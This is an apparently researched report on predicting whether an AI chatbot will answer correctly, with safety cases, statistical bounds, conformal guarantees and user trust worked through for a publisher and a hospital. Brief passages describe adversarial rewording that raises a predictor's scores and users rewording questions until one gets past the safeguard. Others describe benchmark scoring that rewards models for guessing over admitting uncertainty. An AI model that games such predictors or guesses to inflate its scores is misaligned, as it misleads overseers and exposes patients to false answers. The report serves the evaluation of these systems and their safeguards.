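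Changing the model doesn't affect whether a prompt requests private information, so the labels for these probes stay valid. It may change which questions the model answers correctly, and realigning activations can't fix labels that are out of date. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test of correctness predictors in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, applying them to later versions of a model still in training. Their best design, a small network that uses activations from many layers, averaged an AUROC of 0.789 on the version it was trained on, compared with 0.581 for a linear probe. They report that their predictors generalised reasonably well to later versions.

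The publisher's predictor uses activations from a separate open model, so an update to the chatbot doesn't change them and only the labels become outdated. The publisher can rerun a few hundred of its graded questions after each announced update, and at regular intervals in case the supplier makes unannounced changes. The reference answers also need checking, since some will go out of date.

### Rare errors

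As a chatbot improves, there are fewer failures for a predictor to learn from. Di Cicco had a similar shortage, but of successes, when testing whether a model's activations predict that it will repair its own faulty code. The model fixed only 14 of 266 failed programs at the first attempt. With 2,560 activations per example, a probe could easily have separated those 14 from the rest by chance, so Di Cicco drew no conclusion.

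Rare failures also make a predictor harder to test. Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.80 on 1,000 test questions. A standard approximation puts the margin of error at about ±0.03 if the chatbot failed 200 of the questions, but ±0.07 if it failed 20. With 20 failures, the publisher could hardly tell a middling predictor from a good one.

Grading mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of the 980 right answers, it adds about 10 false failures to the 20 real ones. The predictor scores these false failures like any other right answers, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to be about 0.70. Walters and colleagues faced this problem with citations that contradicted the model's answer, a label that applied to only 1% of the graded answers for one model. They had a person assign or confirm every such label, which is feasible because failures are rare.

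Adding harder questions produces more failures, but it also makes the predictor's scores too low for ordinary prompts. Developers then need to recalibrate it on a sample of ordinary prompts.

### Deliberate manipulation

The wording of a prompt can shift confidence estimates. If harmless rewording can move a model's stated confidence from 0.05 to 0.95, someone trying to move it presumably can too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that modern language models remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Predicting before the model answers doesn't protect against this, because the prompt is the predictor's main input.

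The publisher faces little risk from its own editors, but a service open to the public should have testers try to raise the scores of questions its chatbot gets wrong. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the service should also use a separate system to check finished answers.

### What an operator can monitor

Scores are the easiest thing to monitor because nobody has to grade answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the cut-off withheld 40%. A rise to 55% in a month would probably mean that the editors were asking different kinds of questions. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. The publisher's predictor gives a prompt the same score before and after a chatbot update, so its scores can't reveal the update.

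Operators can also run the rewording test from *Calibration Is Not Enough* without any graded answers. They score the same questions under several equivalent sets of instructions and look for large differences in the scores, which can reveal a fault. But a predictor that gives every prompt the same score would also pass, so passing doesn't show that the predictor works.

To find out whether the accepted error rate still holds, someone has to grade a random sample of the answers users received. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 200 should contain about 10 errors, and 20 would be strong evidence that the rate had risen. At 1%, the same sample should contain about two errors, and four could easily be chance, so the publisher would need a sample of 1,000 or more to notice a doubling.

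These audits are more useful if they record each prompt's language and subject and how many searches the chatbot ran. On Kale's questions about fixed facts, GPT-5-mini was right 94.3% of the time when it chose not to search, 85.7% after one search and 65.2% after two. Harder questions probably lead to more searches, but whatever the reason, a second search is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

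The operator needs to audit withheld prompts separately, because users never see what the chatbot would have answered. The operator can have the chatbot answer a sample of these prompts from memory in the background and grade the results. In the earlier example, 230 of the 400 withheld answers, or 57.5%, would have been right. If that share rose to 80%, the publisher would be paying for many needless searches and should retrain the predictor or lower the cut-off.

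Retraining also depends on this audit. Without it, all the new labels come from prompts that the old predictor rated as safe, so the next predictor is trained on few examples of the village-history questions that the old one sent to search.

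## Can a safety case rest on these predictions?

If the travel publisher's chatbot names the wrong architect, the publisher can print a correction. But a nurse who acts on a chatbot's wrong dose may injure a patient, so a hospital needs stronger evidence than a promising AUROC before it deploys the chatbot. Engineers in dangerous industries present such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

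### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Carmakers, healthcare providers and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Writing a safety case begins with listing *hazards*, or potential sources of harm. The *risk* from each hazard combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The writers then break the safety case's overall claim into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and explain why the evidence supports it.

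Safety cases don't have to show that the risk is zero. British regulators ask for it to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator can stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Someone then has to accept the risk that remains.

Safety cases for advanced AI have attracted a lot of interest since 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Most of this work concerns catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. Feakins and colleagues argue that it uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the practice. The safety argument tends to come after a model is finished and to rest on the fact that nobody found a problem in testing. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only part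 of the argument. Safety engineers call a document that merely confirms a decision "paper safety".

False answers are in one respect an easier hazard than catastrophes, because they happen often enough to count.

### A case for one hospital service

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot for questions about using 300 common medicines in adults. Before the chatbot answers a question, a predictor scores how likely it is to answer correctly, and questions that score below a cut-off go to a pharmacist. The hospital claims this service is acceptably safe on its wards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would class this as a constraint-based claim, because it holds only within stated limits. The hospital's claim depends on five smaller claims.

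| Claim | Evidence the hospital needs |
|---|---|
| The main hazard is a false answer that a nurse acts on | Pharmacists' review of what could go wrong with each kind of question, and how badly |
| The service answers only permitted questions | A written list, and tests with questions that fall outside it |
| Fewer than 1% of its answers are false | A graded random sample of answers to permitted questions |
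| Withheld questions get a correct answer in time | Timed trials, from the nurse's question to the pharmacist's reply |
| The hospital would notice a change | Regular graded samples, and a trial run with a deliberately worsened version |

None of this evidence is about the predictor alone. The predictor has to get the error rate under 1% while still letting the model answer enough questions for the service to be worth having.

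The hospital can check early on whether that is realistic. If the chatbot would get a share *μ* of permitted questions wrong and the limit is *α*, even a perfect predictor, which withholds only errors, has to withhold a share *w* such that (*μ* − *w*)/(1 − *w*) = *α*. This gives the minimum in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*:

*w* = (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

If a model gets 10% of questions wrong and at most 1% of the answers it gives may be wrong, the service must withhold at least 9.1% of questions. An imperfect predictor withholds more. In the earlier thousand-prompt example, the minimum was 15.8% and the predictor withheld 40%.

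The hazard claim is incomplete if a missing answer can also do harm. In 2025, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tested SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions by searching approved guidelines and declines when it finds nothing suitable. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* treats the tool's failures to answer as carrying no clinical risk, since they gave the clinician nothing to act on. But according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants in one workshop thought that missing information could sometimes be as harmful as false information, especially if the clinician doesn't know it is missing. The hospital should therefore list delay as a second hazard and tell the nurse plainly when the service has withheld an answer.

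Another weakness of the MHRA's scoring is that it gave SmartGuideline's false answers the lowest severity score because testers found none. But severity measures how harmful a false answer would be, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous when the tool rarely gives one.

**Questions outside the list.** Even with a written list, a nurse can ask about an adult dose and then add that the patient is 14. The chatbot might also give a dose when the nurse asked only about side effects. Another MHRA workshop report, *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, notes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. The hospital can put a separate filter in front of the predictor, grade whole replies, and count any answer outside the list as an error.

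### How many answers someone has to grade

Suppose pharmacists grade 600 of the service's answers and find 30 false ones. The observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher and the sample lucky. The standard way to allow for this is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply to language models. It is the error rate *p* at which a sample this good or better would turn up only 5% of the time. For *k* errors in *n* answers, it solves

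Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *n*. For 30 errors in 600, *p* is 6.7%. The hospital can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 6.7% but not below 5%. To support a claim of 5% with 600 answers, it could afford only about 20 errors.

With no errors, the formula simplifies to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Showing that the error rate is below 1% then takes 299 correct answers, and each error raises the number of answers needed.

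| False answers found | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

Only answered questions count, so if the service withholds answers to 40% of nurses' questions, it needs about 500 questions to produce 299 answers. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 answers without an error.

A service's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. A service with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 299 correct answers in a row. Drawing a new sample after each failure makes it more likely that an unsafe service will pass. A service that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The hospital should therefore fix the sample size beforehand and report every attempt.

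The SmartGuideline evaluation shows that a test of this size is feasible. Doctors graded 436 of SmartGuideline's answers and found no hallucinations, which puts the upper bound on its hallucination rate at 0.7%. ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, had 23 hallucinations in the same number of answers. The MHRA's plan called for at least 203 answers from each system, enough to show that SmartGuideline was better than ChatGPT-4o, but 203 answers without a hallucination would have left the upper bound at 1.5%. SmartGuideline achieved its result by searching a small set of trusted documents, which suggests that a hospital should try that before it builds a predictor.

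However, the test questions came from the same kinds of guidance that the tool searches, so nurses' own questions might be harder. Whether the tool answered also depended on wording, as it answered a question about "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers but not one about "referral criteria". Declining too often was a bigger problem in an early version, which wrongly failed to answer 35 questions. The MHRA's two reports give different totals for the number of questions in that test, 413 and 333, and a safety case would have to resolve the discrepancy.

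The bound also depends on how accurately the answers are graded. If graders miss three in ten false answers, finding none in 299 answers shows that the true rate is below 1.4%, not 1%. On trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer whose wording was similar enough to the reference. That method could accept "Give 50 mg" when the correct answer is "Give 5 mg", so the hospital would want pharmacists to do the grading.

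### Choosing the cut-off on the same answers

The Clopper–Pearson calculation assumes that the hospital chose its cut-off before seeing the graded answers. Suppose it instead tries 20 cut-offs on those answers and keeps the one that lets through the most questions while appearing to meet the limit. Each unsafe cut-off has up to a 5% chance of looking safe by luck. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one unsafe cut-off passed could be as high as 64%. In practice, the cut-offs let through many of the same questions, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%.

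The simplest remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of questions and test it on another. If graded questions are scarce, the hospital can instead divide the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among the 20 cut-offs, testing each at 0.25%. The upper bound for 30 errors in 600 then rises from 6.7% to about 8%. A third option, used in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, is to test each cut-off at the full 5%, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure.

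A valid procedure can still mislead someone who hears only about the systems that pass. Dong and Shinnou repeated their method on 100 random splits of the data for each of seven small open models. They scored finished answers by how much repeated replies disagreed. With a 5% error limit on common-sense questions, Vicuna 13B had no acceptable cut-off in 86 of the splits. In the other 14, its error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%, above the limit. Finding no cut-off counts as a success under the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't imply that a system which passes is likely to be safe. The experiments also didn't divide the 5% among cut-offs, which may have contributed to the result. A hospital that tests a dozen weak chatbots and adopts the only one to pass has the same problem, and should test that one again on new questions.

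### A safe average with a dangerous subgroup

Suppose the 600 graded answers break down like this:

| Questions about | Answers | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with normal kidneys | 540 | 12 | 2.2% |
| Patients with kidney failure | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All patients | 600 | 30 | 5% |

Many medicines need a lower dose when the kidneys fail, so the errors affect the patients they are most likely to harm. The 6.7% bound holds for the service as a whole, but it does not limit the error rate for these patients. *RouteNLP* (2026) describes a system that passes uncertain questions to stronger models, and likewise warns that the system's guarantee is an average over all queries and does not apply to each one. The system does, however, set its thresholds separately for each task, using 500 graded examples per task and model tier.

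The hospital can likewise test each important group separately. Showing that one group's error rate is below 5% takes 59 answers without an error, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. For the 1% limit, ten groups would need 2,990 answers, or 5,280 if the hospital wants 95% confidence that all ten claims are true. A random sample contains few answers about rare groups, so the hospital has to seek out more of them.

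Somebody also has to identify the groups of questions in advance. Pharmacists can look for patterns in the false answers they find, but a group that makes up 1% of questions will contribute only about three answers to a random sample of 299. If the hospital can't test a group it knows is dangerous, it should remove that group from the permitted questions.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods turn almost any score, even a badly calibrated one, into a guarantee by comparing it with the scores of graded examples. They assume that the examples and the new question are *exchangeable*, meaning that they come from the same source in no special order, so any of them could equally well have been the new question.

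An early example for language models is Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), which edits finished answers. With 99 graded questions and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Split each answer into separate claims and score how confident the model is in each.
2. For each graded question, find the lowest cut-off at which deleting the claims below it leaves only true ones, and at which every stricter cut-off does too.
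3. Sort the 99 cut-offs and take the 90th lowest.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off.

The lowest safe cut-off for the new question is unknown. Because the questions are exchangeable, that cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the other 99, and the chosen cut-off is strict enough in 90 of them. With GPT-4, the method raised the share of correct answers on one set of factual questions from 78% to 93% while keeping most of the claims.

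An answer with every claim deleted counts as correct, though. If 50 of 100 replies are blank and 10 of the others are wrong, the system meets its 90% target even though a fifth of its real answers are false. *CRC-Router* (2026), a method for medical AI, similarly measures errors across all cases, limiting the chance that the system both accepts a finding and gets it wrong. A service that answered 100 of 1,000 questions and got 30 wrong would score 3% on this measure, although 30% of its answers were false. A safety case should state whether its guarantee covers the error rate across all questions or only across those the system answers.

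Later methods act before any model answers. Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, start from a router, a program that predicts from the question how well each of several models will do. RACER selects a group of models that should include at least one with the right answer, and it can select a "null model" that stands for declining. Its rule for setting the threshold is

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

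where *k* is the number of failures among *n* graded questions. A failure means that the group contained no correct model or, if every model was wrong, that it left out the null model.

This guarantee covers the choice of models but not the answer the user gets. The selected models vote, and the wrong ones can outvote the right one. The system also still answers if RACER selects the null model along with three real ones. If all three are wrong, the user gets a false answer, but the choice still counts as correct because it included the null model.

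The rule also controls only the average failure rate over many possible sets of graded questions. With 299 questions and a limit of 1%, it allows two failures, since (2 + 1)/(299 + 1) is 1%. The Clopper–Pearson bound for two failures in 299 is 2.1%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which also decides from the input alone, notes that control on average permits frequent violations in individual deployments, and instead limits the chance of any violation. The hospital has only one deployment, so it needs this stronger guarantee.

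For a single chatbot, the hospital doesn't need any of these systems. Dong and Shinnou's calculation works with any score that ranks questions, including one computed before the model answers, as long as the hospital tests the cut-off properly. But a valid guarantee may still allow too many errors to be useful. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer guarantees on both how often the system answers and how often it is right. They report that 75% of its answers were correct, which is far too few for a hospital ward.

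A conformal guarantee no longer holds when the questions change, unless the method accounts for the change. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, cut-offs set on one dataset and applied to another missed their target in 14 of the 16 cases where the model's own error rate was above the limit.

### When the chatbot and its safeguards fail together

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gets 10% of permitted questions wrong. The predictor misses 20% of those errors, and a separate check on finished answers, used alone, would also miss 20%. If the two miss errors independently, users receive wrong answers to 0.4% of permitted questions. If the check instead misses 80% of the errors that the predictor missed, the figure is 1.6%, four times as high.

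Earlier tests give good reason to expect this. They found that language models tend to fail on the same questions, and that a model's internal activity can look the same for a false fact it has learned as for a true one. An outdated dose that appears on hundreds of web pages may cause the chatbot to answer wrongly and also register as familiar in the small model behind the predictor. If the AI model that grades the answers was trained on the same pages, it will mark the dose correct, and the error won't appear in the hospital's statistics.

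*CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) measures shared failure by dividing how often all the models in a group fail on the same question by how often they would if their failures were independent. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions would both be wrong on 1% by chance, so if both are wrong on 5%, the ratio is 5. CopRoute picks models one at a time, each time adding the one that answers the most questions the models already chosen missed. At the same guaranteed risk, it called a median of 24% fewer models than RACER's method.

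The study tested models that answer questions, not a predictor and its target model, but two of its lessons should carry over. The hospital should choose the check that catches the most errors the predictor misses, even if another check is better on its own. It also shouldn't rely on an estimate of the ratio. Kasa and colleagues found these estimates noisy because the models in a large group rarely all fail on the same question. They also found that correcting for the ratio usually made no difference. Their guarantee doesn't depend on the estimate, since the last step counts how often all the selected models fail on fresh questions.

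The hospital can do the same by grading the answers that reach nurses after every safeguard has acted. The errors counted this way include shared failures, unless the graders share them too. Pharmacists who work from current guidelines are more likely than another language model to catch the outdated dose.

### Fallbacks and updates

A fallback that works in a trial can fail on a busy ward. If nurses ask 500 questions a day and the service withholds 40%, pharmacists receive 200 extra questions a day. Nurses who don't want to wait may reword a question until the chatbot answers. If the chatbot would get the question wrong, and each wording has an independent 15% chance of getting past the predictor, there is a 39% chance that at least one of three wordings will get past. The hospital should run its trial with a realistic number of questions, and the system should recognise and withhold reworded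 versions of questions it has already withheld.

Testing each safeguard separately isn't enough either. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a system for small language models that screens requests, chooses how to handle them, finds supporting documents and checks the answer. When they stopped passing the documents to the final check, its accuracy in deciding which answers to release fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although every part still worked. The same could happen if a pharmacist received a nurse's question without the patient details in the earlier messages.

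Monitoring is slow when errors are rare. A pharmacist who grades ten answers a day needs a month to grade 299. If the supplier updates the chatbot every three weeks, the hospital can never finish showing that the current version is safe. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* describes a monitor that correctly certified none of the 16 transfers to new datasets, but using it would require grading every answer.

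The practical solution is to keep the old version running until the new one passes the full test. The contract has to allow this. The hospital also needs a stock of unused questions, because tuning each version on the same questions invalidates the bound, just as trying many cut-offs does.

### What regulators and laboratories ask for

Some British health organisations already have to write safety cases for AI. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers tools that turn conversations with patients into notes. It tells organisations adopting them to appoint a clinical safety officer and to produce a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring framework under the standard DCB0160. The supplier must complete a companion standard, DCB0129. Staff have to review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. The organisation also has to define its own measures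 of accuracy, and should collect its own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's.

Medical device manufacturers in Great Britain must by law manage risk throughout a product's life, and usually follow the international standard ISO 14971. The MHRA says that these rules predate generative AI and need more specific guidance. Participants in its workshop on hallucinations suggested that manufacturers could agree an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitor it afterwards. Some also proposed "No-Go Areas", where a language model should never work without human oversight. Neither idea is formal MHRA policy.

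The rules may soon change. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended staged authorisation for new medical AI models, with close supervision at first. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the commission also wants continuous monitoring in real use instead of a single approval, and a way for the public to look up safety problems with particular devices. The government has not yet formally responded. Staged authorisation would suit a service like the hospital's, because the first few thousand supervised answers could supply the graded sample that the safety case needs.

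AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish error and abstention rates for their models, but they measure these on their own test questions or on samples of their users' conversations. Those figures can help a hospital choose a chatbot, but they can't replace grading the chatbot's answers to a sample of questions from its own nurses, with the hospital's cut-off and safeguards in place.

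## Does predicting reliability make a system trustworthy to its users?

A hospital could prove that fewer than 1% of its chatbot's answers are false and still find that its nurses look up every dose themselves. Or they might trust it so much that they accept 50 mg of a drug whose usual dose is 5 mg. Reliability is how often the system is right, and trust is how often people expect it to be right. Trust is well placed when the two match, ideally for each answer and not only on average. A predictor makes the answers more reliable even if users don't know it exists. Whether it also helps them decide which answers to believe depends on what they see and what they can do about it.

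### How people judge where a model will succeed

In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) asked website visitors to estimate the probability that GPT-4 would answer each of 28 questions correctly. The score for each forecast was its log loss, −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the player gave to what happened. A player who always said 50% would score 0.69 per question. The average player did worse than that on 26 of the 28 questions, and the average loss over all 28 was about 1.40.

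Much of this comes from overconfidence. A player who is always 99% sure and is right 80% of the time has an average loss of 0.93. The game also seems to favour questions where GPT-4's performance was surprising, since Carlini asks visitors to submit more of these. People would probably do better on ordinary questions.

Most users learn what a chatbot can do by trying it and generalising from the results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. A text classifier trained on these responses predicted when people would change their estimates, with an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted a change more often after a wrong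 answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues then used the classifier's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models. GPT-4 came first for a user who relies on a model when at least 50% sure its answer will be correct, but last for a user who needs to be 99% sure. They conclude that large models can create false confidence. In their example, a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus is strictly better than one that can only do arithmetic. But a user who decides that the first model is good at all mathematics will get more wrong answers from it.

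The evidence that large and small models differ is weak, however. At the 99% level, the score almost entirely reflects how much people would doubt the model, on average, on questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best model, the small Alpaca 7B, scored 0.392. People would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. There is stronger evidence that people would have given each of the eight models a better than even chance, on average, on the questions it failed.

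People also struggle to spot errors after a model has answered. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. Larger models and those with more training on instructions or human feedback gave more right answers, but also gave wrong answers where earlier models had avoided answering. Errors remained even on the questions people considered easiest. Participants who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. The models and the people checking them both had low error rates only on easy additions and some anagrams, which are simple to verify.

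Those models are old, and some newer ones decline to answer much more often. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented species and let them reply "NA". The models described between 0.5% (GPT-5-nano) and 92% (Llama 3.2 3B) of the invented species anyway. A user who has learned from one model that a confident answer usually means real knowledge could be badly misled by another.

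### Showing people the model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether people can judge a model's confidence from what it writes. In its experiments, 301 participants each read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares the AUROC of these estimates with that of the model's internal confidence, which participants could not see.

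| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models contained much more information about which answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling them apart.

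Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the phrase expressed more confidence. When the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at ranking answers. The study simulated this matching by keeping only the estimates where the phrase happened to fit. No participant used a system whose phrases consistently matched its confidence, so the study can't show how people's habits would change over weeks of using one.

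Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer, and they kept the model's 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence did not raise participants' accuracy. They mostly lacked specialist knowledge, so when warned that an answer was doubtful, they had nothing better to use. The same warning should be more useful to the publisher's editors, who can search the web, and to the hospital's nurses, who can ask a pharmacist.

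The warning also has to come from a tested score. Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, are overconfident on average, so repeating a model's own stated confidence could mislead users further.

### Relying too much on answers that pass

Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a predictor may cause over-reliance, because users may take "safer" to mean "safe". They think the benefits outweigh this risk, but whether they do depends on how carefully people checked answers before they had the predictor.

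In the earlier thousand-prompt example, the chatbot alone gives 200 wrong answers. If editors check everything and catch 90% of the errors, 20 reach print. With the predictor, only 30 of the 600 accepted answers are wrong. But if the editors stop checking accepted answers, all 30 reach print, even if the fallback never makes a mistake. The publisher does much less checking but prints more errors. To get back down to 20, its editors still have to catch a third of the errors in the accepted answers.

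Those errors may also be harder for people to catch, because predictors seem to rely heavily on how familiar a subject is, and editors are probably less suspicious of familiar subjects. The publisher can measure this by planting wrong answers among the accepted ones and comparing how many the editors catch before and after the predictor is introduced. The planted errors would be corrected before anything goes to print.

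If editors respond to a refusal by pasting the question into another chatbot that makes the same mistakes, all 170 errors the predictor stopped in that example will still reach the final text. A trial should therefore follow each question until the editor has an answer and count the errors in that text.

### Whose questions go unanswered

Predictors tend to withhold answers about obscure subjects, often with good reason. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why models get obscure facts wrong. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

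generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and *δ* measures a form of miscalibration that the first stage of training keeps small. If someone's birthday never appears in the training data, nothing distinguishes the right date from the other 364. The model therefore sorts the dates badly, and must also generate many wrong ones.

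The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later training can teach it to decline instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong.

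Even a well-calibrated predictor can treat subjects unequally. Suppose the publisher's predictor scores every question either 0.95 or 0.60, both scores are accurate, and the cut-off is 0.85.

| | 100 questions about famous buildings | 100 questions about village halls |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.95 and answered | 80 | 20 |
| Scored 0.60 and withheld | 20 | 80 |
| Error rate among answers | 5% | 5% |
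| Right answers withheld | 12 of 88 (14%) | 48 of 67 (72%) |

Editors who write about villages get equally reliable answers, but they miss most of the correct answers the chatbot could have given them. A lower cut-off for villages would restore those answers, but 40% of the newly released answers would be wrong. The publisher can avoid this choice by improving the fallback for villages, for example by giving the chatbot access to local archives.

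Withholding answers is harder to defend when the predictor is less accurate for one group of users but the chatbot is not. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with no detectable difference between the two languages tested. A predictor could still fail in one of those languages, as the probe trained on French questions failed in Japanese. Operators should therefore measure how many right answers they withhold and how many wrong ones they let through for each language and region.

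### Questions without one right answer

A question about someone's birth year has one right answer, but "What is the longest river in the world?" has two common answers, the Nile and the Amazon, depending on how geographers measure them. If the reference answer is the Nile, the predictor will learn to estimate whether the chatbot answers "the Nile".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the study by Kalai and colleagues, acknowledges that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. In its example, a user asks a question about phones, meaning land lines, and the chatbot answers for mobile phones. A grader can't detect that error from the question and answer alone. Labels can also go out of date. The errors in the medical genetics study were concentrated in questions on evolving science and on reasoning with probabilities.

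Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object more broadly that both evaluation and regulation favour claims that are easy to verify and overlook answers that pass accuracy checks but still mislead. In the case of Halifax Town Hall, "Charles Barry" matches the reference answer, but a guidebook that names only him leaves out the son who finished the building.

Predictors are still useful for the many questions that have one answer. To extend them to disputed questions, developers could ask several experts to grade each answer and use the share who accept it as the label. However, a score of 0.6 could then mean either that the chatbot will answer wrongly four times in ten, or that four in ten experts reject the answer it always gives. In the first case the chatbot should run a search, and in the second it should explain the dispute. Developers would do better to predict separately whether experts agree and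 whether the chatbot will be right when they do.

### Who gains from a loose or strict cut-off

The publisher's cut-off of 0.85 came from comparing a £6 search with a £40 error. If the chatbot's supplier sets the cut-off, it will compare its own costs. A supplier that pays for the search but loses only £10 in goodwill from an error would choose 0.40, which is too low for the publisher. One that expects an error to cost it £600 in legal claims would choose 0.99, which is too high.

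Published scores can give suppliers a reason to make their models decline more questions or guess more often. Declining everything difficult can raise the accuracy of the answers a model gives, while guessing can raise its share of correct answers over all questions. Kalai and colleagues show the effect of guessing with two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore scores higher on plain accuracy. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. By declining questions as it usually does, GPT-5-mini therefore lost about six right answers and avoided about 56 wrong ones per 100 questions.

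Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which always gets zero. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, so they favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The other, WildBench, gave a little, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

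They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. To test this, they applied a simple safeguard to four models. Each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA before and after the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score when the prompt states that an error costs 1 point |
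|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would adopt the safeguard if it scored answers using the stated penalty for errors, but would reject it if it looked only at accuracy, even though the safeguard reduces errors. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when the stated penalty is zero, but for that case they replaced it with a different procedure that picks the better of two answers.

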